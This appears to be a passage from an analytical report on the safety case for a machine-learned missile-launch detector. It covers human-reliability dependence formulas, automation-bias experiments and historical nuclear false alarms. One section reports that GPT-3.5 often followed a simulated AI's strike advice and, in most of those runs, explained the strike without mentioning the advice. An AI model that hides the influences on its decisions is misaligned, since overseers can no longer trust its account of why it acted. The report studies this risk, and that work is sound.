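Its designers could bring it within the limit by giving it a smaller job. Hand-written software, built to level A or B, would remain the main detector for the images, and the learned detector would point out spots that the main one had not reported. If the learned detector missed a launch, the crew would still get any warning they would have had without it. The display would mark its reports as unconfirmed until another sensor detected the same launch, and trials would have shown that crews wait for that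 confirmation. An analyst might then rate both a missed launch and a false alarm by the learned detector as major failures, which correspond to level C.

This should not break EASA's ban on reducing levels, because the learned detector's failures would do less harm in the first place. But they would do less harm only as long as crews used the detector as intended. If crews came to treat its silence as an all-clear and paid less attention to the main detector, a missed launch could again be hazardous or catastrophic, and level C would be too low.

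The programme would then set the two error limits for the whole arrangement. After each update, engineers could run the new version through all the recorded images without the crews, but the crews would still need retesting, as they would under the nuclear rules.

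## Whether people catch the detector's errors

An analyst who counts the crew as a safeguard assumes that they stay reliable when the detector is wrong. Suppose a crew who studied the evidence without the detector would mistake a harmless event for an attack once in 100 times. The analyst can divide the rate of false launch reports by 100 only if the crew do just as well after seeing the word "launch" on their screen. If the word makes them more likely to see an attack, the reduction is smaller, and there may be none.

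Engineers call this effect dependence, and nuclear analysts have used formulas to estimate it for more than 40 years. Psychologists have studied it more directly by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Formulas for dependence

The formulas come from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, a manual for estimating how often operators make mistakes. Engineers usually call it NUREG/CR-1278, after its report number, or THERP, after its method. An analyst first estimates the basic error probability, *k*, the chance that a person gets a task wrong when nothing earlier affects them, and then picks one of five levels of dependence between that task and the previous one. The formula for that level gives the chance of an error when the previous task has gone wrong.

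| Dependence | Chance of a second error | If *k* is 0.01 | Reduction factor | If *k* is 0.1 | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.06 | 17 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.15 | 7 | 0.23 | 4 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each reduction factor is one divided by the chance of an error, rounded. The formulas add to *k* a twentieth of the gap between *k* and 1 at low dependence, a seventh at moderate dependence and half at high dependence.

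This limits how much a better crew can help. At moderate dependence, even a crew who never made a mistake on their own (*k* = 0) would have a one in seven chance of error. They would cut false warnings by a factor of seven at most, which is less than the factor of ten that process engineers usually allow. At low dependence, a crew could reach a factor of ten only if they erred no more than once in 19 times on their own.

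The handbook deals with one human action that follows another, so an analyst who applies it to a missile crew has to treat the detector as the first person. The NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook has a similar example, in which a technician sets up test equipment and uses it to adjust three instruments. If his errors were independent and he got each adjustment wrong once in 100 times, he would get all three wrong once in a million times.

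If the technician sets up the test equipment wrongly, which the draft also assumes happens once in 100 times, all three instruments will seem to need adjusting. The draft assumes that half of these set-up mistakes are small. After a small mistake, he adjusts the first instrument without suspecting anything. He becomes suspicious at the second instrument nine times in ten, and if he doesn't, he adjusts the third as well. After a large mistake, he is much more likely to stop and check. Multiplied together, these chances mean that he gets all three instruments wrong about once in 2,000 times, or 500 times as often as a calculation that treats the errors as independent would suggest. The detector's crew face the same difficulty when a false report looks plausible, because they are using the faulty instrument to judge everything else.

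The formulas also show how much the risk is understated when the crew, a senior commander and a national leader are counted as three independent safeguards. If each alone would accept one false report in 100, and their errors were independent, all three would accept one in a million. With moderate dependence at every step, including between the detector's error and the crew's, they would accept about one in 290, and with high dependence, one in eight.

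The weak point of this method is the choice of level, and little evidence supports the levels themselves. The draft presented its values as interim. An earlier attempt placed the three middle levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to certainty, but this made the jump from zero to low dependence too large. The present values were chosen because the results looked realistic. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook recommended revising the values as data came in, and that analysts have kept using them unchanged.

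Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from experiments. If people make an error at rate *p* after an earlier error, and at rate *k* without one, the degree of dependence is (*p* − *k*) / (1 − *k*), which runs from 0 when the errors are independent to 1 when the second is certain to follow the first. For students starting up a simulated reactor, they got values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, all above the handbook's moderate level of 14%. I would not rely on these numbers yet, because each comes from 16 trials or fewer. Also, both actions in every listed pair failed together at least once, so pairs with little dependence may be missing.

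In a newer NRC model, analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation for the next person. This suits the missile crew better than a choice among five labels, because a false launch report changes what the crew expect to see on the radar and limits how long they have to respond.

### Pilots and a false engine fire

The best-known experiments on following false alarms tested real pilots on professional equipment. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could follow a wrong automated message or miss something the automation had failed to report. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire.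 Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though they had been reminded during their preparation that five other indicators would show a real fire.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review for nuclear safety analysts, reports that pilots in the same research programme had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false alert. A crew's predictions of their own behaviour are therefore poor evidence for a safety case.

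Taken at face value, this result shows almost complete dependence, so the pilots should be credited with a reduction factor of about one. They also had independent evidence that the alarm was false, which is what the missile crew need. On this reading, the experiment strongly supports the no-credit rule.

But the pilots may have acted reasonably. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while a real fire could destroy it, so a pilot who is unsure loses little by obeying the alert. The missile crew has more to lose by accepting a false report, because doing so could start a war, so I would expect them to look harder at the other evidence. But if their instructions tell them to start a checklist as soon as "launch" appears, they are in much the same position as the pilots, trained to respond to the message and given little reason to question it.

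Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An armed service that wanted to know why a crew had accepted a false report would therefore need a record of which displays the crew had opened and when, because the crew might misremember whether they had checked the radar.

Stein's review includes results from medicine, where the tasks are closer to reading an image. In controlled studies, clinicians dropped a correct answer for a wrong one after automated guidance at rates of 6% to 11%. In one study of heart traces, junior doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the experimenters made the computer's readings wrong. In another study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.

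By those last figures, an aid would have to be accurate in roughly 70% to 80% of cases to do more good than harm, and many are that accurate. A hospital could accept an aid that helps on average if its errors were about equally serious. The average is much less useful for judging a missile detector, because one error that led to war would outweigh a thousand correct reports of test launches.

### A simulated crisis with North Korea

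*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that comes closer to the missile crew's problem. Its 113 participants read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but the experimenter had controlled the assessments.

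After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one group, the AI's assessments held up in all four, while in another, the AI once gave a plainly unreasonable warning about a low-risk situation. In the fifth crisis, which served as the test, the 25 indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

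Among people whose AI had been reliable so far, 31.4% ordered the strike, compared with 8.8% of people with no AI and 9.1% of people who had seen the AI fail. These percentages fit counts of 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44 people, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. Still, a threefold difference between groups looking at the same indicators is hard to dismiss.

Yang and Park's formula can convert these rates into a degree of dependence. With 8.8% as the basic error rate, the reliable AI raised people's error rate about 25% of the way from 8.8% to 100%, which is between the handbook's moderate and high levels of dependence. For people who had seen the AI fail, the degree of dependence was close to zero.

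The experimenter gave the same task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Without the AI's assessment, neither model ordered a strike in the fifth crisis. With advice from a reliable AI, GPT-3.5 ordered one in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 explained the decision without mentioning the advice. Newer models may behave differently, but a programme that wanted a second model to check the detector would have to test whether that model also followed the first answer it saw.

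### Cadets and the public

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested far more people on a simpler military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

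Each person first recorded an answer. In most rounds, they then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

People changed their answer after 23% of the suggestions. The predicted chance of switching after an AI's suggestion was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. If crews follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to trust the detector when it is wrong. The survey can't establish this because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

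These switching rates don't give a reduction factor, because they include people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one, which is good use of advice. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who know they are guessing have good reason to listen to someone else.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin separated good switches from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

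The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These percentages are unsuitable as failure rates because the totals are about what one would expect if they included every easy trial with AI advice, and the AI was right in about half of those. The relevant rate is the share of wrong advice that people followed. Kahn and colleagues estimated this at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, using a regression on wrong-advice trials alone that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

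Their tentative explanation is that West Point's military and AI training helped. This is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the comparison group. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and AI chatbots became familiar in between.

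The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but a crew who learn that engineers built their detector to level A may check its reports less carefully, although level A does not measure how often it mistakes a glint for a missile. Less careful checking could undo some of the safety that the developers gained through extra rigour.

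### What the rates would be worth as credit

An analyst could calculate a reduction factor by dividing one by the share of wrong advice that people followed. The factors below were calculated this way and are not the experimenters' findings.

| Experiment | People | Followed wrong advice | Range at 95% confidence | Implied reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crisis, AI reliable so far | Mostly without relevant expertise | 31.4% | 19% to 48% | About 3 |
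| Nuclear crisis, AI had failed once | The same | 9.1% | 4% to 21% | About 11 |
| Aircraft identification | Young, university-educated public | 18.2% | 15% to 21% | About 5.5 |
| Aircraft identification | West Point cadets | 8.3% | 4% to 12% | About 12 |

The ranges for the nuclear crisis assume the group sizes given above. The cadets performed best, and their range corresponds to a factor between 8 and 23. This does not clearly support a factor of ten, and no group's results support a factor of 100.

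The results also don't support giving people no credit for catching errors whenever a machine advises them. Most participants rejected wrong advice when they could see evidence against it. The pilots were the exception, but they had a reason to obey that a missile crew would not have.

Copying any of these factors into a safety case for a missile detector would be a mistake. In the nuclear experiment, 68% of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and the cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit. Stein reports that experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices, though not immune, so a trained warning crew might do better than these groups.

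The nuclear experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a person, so its participants may have deferred to any confident adviser, not just a machine. This hardly affects the crew's reduction factor, because a false warning they accept is equally dangerous whatever made them accept it. But it does affect the choice of remedy, because replacing the detector with a human analyst would not solve the problem if people defer to confident advice in general.

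In the aircraft experiments, everybody committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Missile crews normally see the detector's report first, so they have no earlier judgement to defend and may accept the report more easily.

The advisers in those experiments were also wrong about half the time, while a useful detector would almost always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A crew that has had a year of good experience with the detector could therefore be worse at catching its errors than people who had used it for ten minutes.

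The stakes could raise or lower the error rate, and no survey can determine which. People who believe that millions of lives depend on them may check everything twice, or they may be too frightened and rushed to think clearly.

These experiments also didn't measure the rate needed for the multiplication of safeguards, which is how well people do when the radar has failed to expose a false report. The participants could all have seen that the advice was doubtful, because the 25 indicators or the shape of the aircraft contradicted it. They were like a crew whose radar is working and shows an empty sky. I see no reason to think people would do better without that contradicting evidence.

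### Rejecting a report that is true

A crew who catch false reports simply by distrusting the detector will also reject true ones. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own wrong judgement.

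In the cadet experiment, Kahn and colleagues recorded algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. The figures probably overstate the aversion. If about half the trials carried correct advice, people "rejected" it nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe unless the count includes many people who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

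False alarms more reliably make people ignore an aid. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task, a stand-in for flying, while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As the experimenters made the display more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less often and did better at the tracking task, presumably because they were giving the alerts less attention. A missile crew might also start giving alerts less attention, and nobody would notice until a real launch.

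In the nuclear experiment's most encouraging result, people who had seen the AI fail followed its wrong advice only 9.1% of the time. They may have started to weigh the evidence for themselves, as the thesis suggests, or they may have decided that the AI was useless. The fifth crisis doesn't show which, because the AI gave every participant wrong advice. If the AI had instead given a correct warning that the indicators only partly supported, the responses would have shown whether seeing a failure had made people better judges or just more sceptical.

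Expectations also affect whether people trust an AI's output. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop that simulated a nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported what they already thought and to dismiss it when it did not. Decisions often followed the people who spoke most confidently, and participants noted that hierarchies can silence dissent. The workshop was a discussion exercise and did not measure error rates.

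If warning crews behave similarly, their ability to catch a false launch report will depend on how tense the political situation is. In peacetime, they don't expect an attack, so they are likely to doubt the report. During a confrontation, they already fear an attack, so they are more likely to believe it. An assessment that credited crews with their average catch rate from peacetime exercises would then overstate how often they catch errors in a crisis, when an error is most dangerous.

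### When the detector reports nothing

The recent survey experiments did not test missed launches. Participants in the aircraft studies always had to give an answer, and they could not change it when no advice appeared. Evidence about what people do when an aid gives no warning comes mainly from the older work.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and made recommendations. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better overall. *Automation* explains how this can happen, using a similar comparison in which people with the aid did modestly better on events it handled correctly but missed events it failed to report. Both groups faced the same events, so the experimenters could attribute these omissions to the aid rather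 than to general inattention.

Alberdi (2009) examined the same kind of error in computer-assisted cancer detection, a close civilian parallel to the missile detector. A program marks possible signs of disease, and a person, who is free to ignore the marks, makes the decision. The danger is that the person assumes an unmarked area is free of disease.

The earlier sections gave the crew no credit for catching a launch the detector missed, because nothing would prompt them to act. These experiments suggest that the detector's silence may also make the crew less likely to act on other evidence. A radar operator who sees a faint track might raise the alarm at once if there were no satellite detector, but may dismiss the track as noise if the detector reports nothing. An analyst who credits the radar as an independent backup therefore has to test the radar crew while they can see that the detector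 is reporting nothing. A test without the detector may overstate how reliable the crew will be in use.

A second person does not seem to help much. In a separate study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow automated directions that contradicted other information. This is another reason to treat a missile crew as a single safeguard, regardless of its size.

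### Measures that help people check

Having people judge before they see the advice looks like the most promising change. The two groups who did this followed wrong advice 8% and 18% of the time. Participants in the nuclear experiment followed it 31% of the time, and nearly every pilot in the engine-fire trials did. But these were different people doing different tasks, and no experiment directly compared judging before seeing the advice with judging after, so the benefit is unproven.

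Having the crew judge before they see the detector's output would also be awkward to arrange in a warning centre. The satellite produces an image every ten seconds, so somebody has to tell the crew which ones to examine, and a request to look at one spot already suggests a launch. Engineers could hide the detector's label and score until the crew had recorded their own judgement of the image and the radar, and could mix its reports with harmless image sequences that the crew must also judge. This would use up part of the few minutes available, but it would give the crew regular practice and produce a record of how often they are right on their own, which is the value of *k* used in the dependence formulas.

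Letting people experience failures in training has better experimental support. In the nuclear experiment, the strike rate returned to that of people without an AI after one obvious failure. Stein reports that aviation training works better when instructors make the automation fail than when they only warn that it could, although some bias remains. He also cites the Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, which killed three people. A later analysis attributed the attacks to unwarranted trust in the system's classifications, encouraged by training that put too little emphasis on independent checks.

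In the study of two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced the errors they made by following wrong directions, but did not reduce their failures to notice what the automation had missed. Trainers who want to reduce missed launches should probably have crews practise finding launches the detector did not report, rather than only teach them about the bias.

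Access to the underlying evidence seems to help a little. Horowitz and Kahn found that people given AI advice switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they could see less of the aircraft and had less time. But access alone does not ensure that people catch errors. The pilots had five other indicators, and the people in the nuclear experiment had all 25 that the AI's assessment supposedly used. The crew need a procedure that makes them check the raw image and the radar before they report, and enough time to follow it.

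Some popular remedies have worked less well. In the clinical study with biased AI, clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when the AI gave no explanations and 9.1 points when it did, a difference that was not significant. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but an employer can't create that feeling by adding a signature to a form. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

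*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on accidents with cars, airliners and air defences, and recommends a combination of training, design and organisational processes. A missile-warning service would also have to repeat the training. In the nuclear experiment, people saw the AI fail at most a few scenarios before it gave its false warning, and nobody knows whether they would still apply the lesson after six months of correct reports. The service could regularly show crews detector failures, but it should use a simulator with no connection to the live network, to avoid repeating the false alarm of 1979.

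## What crews can check during a nuclear attack warning

In most of the experiments, people could reject wrong advice because they had evidence against it. A missile-warning crew may lack such evidence or get it too late, depending on which sensors can detect a missile, how soon they detect it, and how the crew's judgement fits into attack assessment. In attack assessment, crews and commanders decide whether sensor reports show a real attack. Public documents describe the American process fairly well.

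### The minutes available

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out an unofficial timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket's exhaust and sends the data to several warning centres |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
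| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides |
| 17 to 22 | The order goes out and launch crews authenticate it |
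| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The crews have about three minutes to make their first judgement without radar, because the missiles come into the radars' view at least six minutes later. By then the president may already have heard the options for striking back. Radar evidence can still affect the president's decision, but it arrives only two to seven minutes before the deadline for giving the order.

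Missiles from submarines close to the coast leave even less time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false warning of such a missile off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, took the call and later said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

During those minutes, increasingly senior people join the discussion. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators for the Armed Services Committee, describes three kinds of conference call. Duty officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference when the sensors pick up something unclear. If the head of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in people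 such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference adds the president.

From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 display conferences on routine matters and 147 on possible threats to North America. The senators counted four threat assessment conferences in that time, and there had never been a missile attack conference. The system has since changed, and a 2011 military instruction mentions "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, which look like successors to these conferences.

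Hart and Goldwater also wanted one commander to judge whether the country was under attack and another to manage the response, because each job would be hard enough under pressure. Blair reported that Strategic Command had since become more central to assessing attacks and notifying the president, and its commander also presents the options for retaliation. If so, the person who first explains the warning to the president may also recommend how to respond.

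### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The US warning system uses infrared satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars to bounce radio waves off the missile itself. Officials call this "dual phenomenology", and it works because something that looks like a missile to one kind of sensor seldom looks like one to the other. Sunlight on high cloud can look hot to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Radars can also pick up echoes from the moon, which has no exhaust for an infrared satellite to detect. In 1960 such echoes caused a radar in Greenland to generate a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

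*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the 2011 instruction, which Strategic Command may have replaced since. The instruction still relied on both kinds of sensor, and it rated each kind green if it covered at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. Both ratings could be green while a missile flew through a gap in the radar coverage, so the crew would wait for confirmation that the radar could not give.

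The radars may also have been destroyed. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many ground-based sensors and command posts early in an attack. This makes it hard to write a rule for when the crew should believe a satellite warning. If they must always have radar confirmation, an enemy can keep them from reporting an attack by destroying the radar first. If they may rely on the satellite alone when the radar is out of service, they could mistake a glint for an attack during a power cut.

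A second infrared satellite is a faster but weaker check than a radar. For some regional warnings, the 2011 instruction called for two satellites to view the same area from different angles. This would help with glints, since sunlight reflected towards one satellite will usually miss the other. It would help less with a large fire, which looks hot from every angle. But the second satellite's data could be ready by minute 4, when the crew have to give their first judgement and the radars can't yet detect anything.

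The instruction also describes the trade-off between missed launches and false, or "anomalous", reports as adjustable, and states that anomalous reports can never be eliminated. Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, but they want far fewer in warnings of nuclear attack on North America. Hayes points out that both kinds of warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground sites, so a fault in one could affect the other.

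In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the button twice, to release a regional missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action helps prevent an accidental release, but not a mistake about what is on the screen.

### How people rejected earlier warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet attack. The attack was simulated data that had somehow entered the live system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the warning radars, and found no sign of an attack in either. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the simulated data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes from its first appearance to judge that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had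 taken off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president.

Herbert Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would have believed the simulated attack. Whether he is right depends on where the AI got its data. If it used the output of NORAD's computer, Lin is probably right. If it took data directly from the satellites and radars, it would have had the same evidence as the officers who rejected the warning.

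On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. One missile's predicted impact area covered parts of Alaska, Canada and Oregon. A second sensor could not have shown that the warning was false, because the missiles were real. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers worked out that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

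The next false warnings began on 3 June 1980, when a screen at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and soon afterwards 200. Six minutes after the first false display, it showed 2,020. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains that a faulty minicomputer at NORAD was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros.

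Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts had three reasons to reject this warning. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed from one command post to another. Crews could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of coastal radar sent data directly to all four posts, as well as through NORAD's computer.

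Less than two minutes after the first false display, Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines. Its duty officer had instructions to give this order on any indication of an attack, so the step involved very little judgement. After the incident, the duty officer had, under most conditions, to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's messages first. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to close the incident. But the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because the conference had started, although NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

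The investigators disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views are compatible if the main danger was that Soviet officers would see American forces preparing for war and react.

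Stanislav Petrov had less information when he rejected the Soviet satellite warning in September 1983. The satellites are usually thought to have detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov later said he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed them. The first reason relied on an assumption about American strategy, and would not have helped him if the satellites had reported 500 missiles or if American war plans had begun with a small strike.

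In January 1995, Russian radars detected a large weather rocket launched from the coast of Norway. It looked like the start of an American attack, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), and President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Because the rocket was real, an infrared satellite could have confirmed the launch and made the warning more convincing. The usual account is that the Russians relaxed when tracking showed the rocket was not heading for Russia.

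For the example detector, the most useful difference between these cases is where the error began. In November 1979 and June 1980, it began in computers that handled data after the sensors had collected it, so crews could find it by checking the sensors. The detector's false reports would begin with the sensor, so checking the raw image might not expose them. The 1983 case is the most similar, but the account of it depends largely on one man's memory. The American alerts of 1979 and 1980 are much better documented, but they are weaker evidence that a crew would recognise a glint.

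### Why the past cases prove little

The conference counts don't give a reliable reduction factor. Officers passed four of 147 possible threats, about one in 37, to a more senior threat assessment conference, but many of the 147 may have been easy to dismiss, and nobody knows how many would have fooled an ordinary person with a checklist. If all 147 were equally good tests, we could be 95% confident that the system would mistake fewer than about 2% of such events for an attack. If only the four that were passed on were real tests, the limit would be 53%.

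The list of incidents is also incomplete. Until June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by faulty computers or communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn of a six-second false warning on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. Blair wrote in the 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

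Even for famous false alarms, sources can disagree on details such as the date. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 1980.

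Engineers did not fully explain the faults. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure of November 1979. On 6 June, NORAD did reproduce the false warnings of 3 June, and doing so sent bomber crews back to their aircraft. But Brown then told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests.

All of these incidents took place outside a major military confrontation. In 1979, calm relations with Moscow made some people doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alerts could have been more dangerous during a crisis or during Soviet missile tests. A test launch would have made a false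 alarm especially hard to dismiss, because officers checking the satellites would have found real missiles.

The cases are also all false alarms. Nobody has launched a nuclear attack on either country, so no crew has had the chance to notice or overlook an attack that its equipment missed. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if one had followed the faulty data of June 1980, but they left the question open. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews decided that the data were wrong.

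### How often an alert would be real

Even an accurate warning system will give mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects 99% of attacks but also gives one false alert every 1,000 days. In a million days, it would give about one real alert and 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

The chance that an alert is real is *pd* / (*pd* + *f*), where *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* is the share of attacks the system detects and *f* is the number of false reports per day. If *pd* is about one in a million and the system gives only one false report every 100,000 days (about 274 years), about 9% of alerts are real. For half of alerts to be real, false reports would have to be about as rare as attacks.

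The example detector gives three false reports a year and catches 95% of launches. With the same chance of attack, about one in 8,600 of its reports would be real. For the improved version, which gives one false report every five years, about one in 580 would be real.

In the 1979–80 conferences, a threat was also more likely to be real once it reached more senior officers. Duty officers discussed a possible threat about every four days, while threat assessment conferences, which brought in more senior officers, took place about every 137 days. If 99% of real attacks reached each stage, the chance that the threat was real would have risen from about one in 270,000 when duty officers discussed it to about one in 7,400 at a threat assessment conference.

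Nobody can measure the daily chance of an attack, and it changes with politics. These are the chances that an alert is real for three invented values:

| Chance of an attack that day | One false report every 1,000 days | One false report every 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 9% |
| One in 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |

A crew would therefore be right to take a report more seriously during a crisis. But they would have to know roughly how much more seriously, and their fear of an attack is a poor guide to its probability. False reports may also become more frequent if both sides are moving forces and testing missiles.

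Checking a detector's report against an independent radar can help about as much as making the detector's false reports 100 times rarer. Suppose the radar confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the detector's false reports. Its confirmation then multiplies the odds that an attack is real by 99, which raises a chance of one in 1,000 to 9%. But if half of the false reports had a cause that also made the radar report an attack, its confirmation would only about double the odds, to one in 500.

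False reports also affect how crews behave, and it is hard to find a rate at which they learn the right response. If one occurred every 1,000 days, a crew that dismissed every report would be right more than 99.9% of the time, until an attack came. In June 1980, Brown wanted to rely on "human safeguards" against false alarms, but he told Carter he was also determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real attack warning.

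If the detector falsely reported an attack once every 100,000 days on average, a warning centre would have only a 7% chance of seeing a false report in 20 years. Most of its crews would never see the detector make this mistake, so they would have good reason to trust it. Yet if it did report an attack in peacetime, there would be a ten in eleven chance that the report was false.

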